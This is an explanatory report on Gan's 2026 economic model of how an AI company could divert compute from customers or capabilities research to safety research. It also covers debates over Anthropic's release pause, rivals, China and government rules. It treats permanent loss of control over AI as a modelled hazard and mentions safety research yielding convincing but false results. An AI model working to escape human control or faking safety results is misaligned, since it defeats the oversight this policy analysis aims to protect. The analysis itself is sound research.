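More compute for safety has to come from customers or from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare how much taking compute from each source reduces risk for a given loss to customers. The model has one AI company, which at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. The company initially gives 50 percent of its compute to capabilities research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety.

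Risk in the model comes from using models at their current level of capability and from making them more capable. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

monthly hazard = (risk from use + risk from new capabilities) × e^(−S)

The probability of permanently losing control of AI is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the period. At full speed, H is about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75 percent. In the main result, safety research roughly halves H, which lowers the probability to 51 percent.

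Gan allows the company to reduce customers' services by 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months, and compares ways of spending that sacrifice on safety:

| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% until capabilities are 30% of the way to the endpoint, then 5% | 52.1% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51.0% |

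All the extra compute in these cases comes from compute that would have served customers, so capabilities arrive on the same dates. Using it early helps because the resulting knowledge protects against more of the danger. It also takes less away from customers, because the company then has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with.

Taking compute for safety from capabilities research can be better in other circumstances. Slowing capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability, but it also delays when the company finishes that research and can give the freed chips to customers. The compute for safety should come from customers if they can use all those chips, but some should also come from capabilities research if they can use none of them. Capabilities research should also give up more as the total compute given up for safety grows, because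 each further cut hurts customers more when they have little compute left.

In the model, once capabilities research has more than 64 percent of compute, it is better to take compute from that research than from customers, however much customers can use. Anthropic may be above that threshold. Its accounts imply that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users and internal work, so the share for capabilities research may be below 64 percent.

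The fall from 75 to 51 percent follows from the model's assumptions, and Gan does not present it as a forecast. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, which also supposed that strict safety rules could cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats those rules as a year-long pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause produces the same cut. As a result, a year of ordinary safety research removes almost two-thirds of later hazard. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the policy that lowered the risk to 51 percent lowers it to 14 percent.

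The model also assumes that safety knowledge never becomes obsolete, that danger ends when AI reaches the top expert level, and that half of ordinary safety learning requires no dedicated compute. It further assumes that a regulator can see and enforce every division of compute, and that safety research never produces a convincing but false result, the failure Bowkis and colleagues fear most.

Gan's model assumes that by the end of the period, better AI makes capabilities research ten times as productive per chip but safety research no more productive. This assumption is especially important for automated alignment research because if AI could do that research well, safety compute might be worth more later, as the AI Futures Project expects. In the model, waiting could be better only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the period, and even that might not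 be enough. The case for spending early is therefore strongest if automated alignment research works poorly.

Gan also tests rules that a regulator has to set before knowing how safety research works. In the cases tested, this uncertainty hardly matters unless safety research also advances capabilities, as the honest coding agent would. If it does, customers lose less than expected under the rule, so the regulator could have required more safety research. Not knowing this in advance raises the chance of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points when customers can use all the freed chips.

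### Motives, rivals and governments

Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, though index funds also had to buy them. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had told prospective investors in October about a delay of more than a month, describing it as a business risk, and then presented it to the public as leadership on safety. An AI entrepreneur quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says that rules for frontier companies would let the incumbents shape the law and shut others out.

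The October disclosure is also evidence that the delay was real, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. A rule that serves a company's interests can still be a good one. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei asking for federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and for companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that only wanted to protect itself would probably not ask for either.

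The objection that outsiders can't check the commitments is harder to answer. Anthropic is the only source for both the original training date and the new one, and it decides which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. Embedded evaluators and audited compute reports could provide independent evidence. But Mowshowitz thinks companies have so far given evaluators less access than employees have, because the companies want to protect their secrets. He also doubts that mandatory audits would accomplish much unless the law specified the consequences of failing one.

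If one company pauses, its rivals may continue. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause pledge for a similar reason. This is a good argument for the binding rules Amodei wants, which would also cover companies' internal use of models.

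American rules would not bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying their models and methods. It also argues that racing ahead with weak security could give China the most advanced models almost immediately. Both points depend on Chinese companies being less able to advance alone than they appear. Even if both points are right, the group thinks a slowdown in the US alone could last at most about a year.

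The US government may refuse to require even that much. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's September call, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the same call as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic and other companies have signed an agreement with Trump, but the agreement only commits them to police themselves.

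The AI Futures Project thinks state governments, or agreements between companies, might be enough to enforce some of its proposals. Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards while legislation is pending, but he concedes that some of the coordination that would slow progress most is legally difficult without government support.
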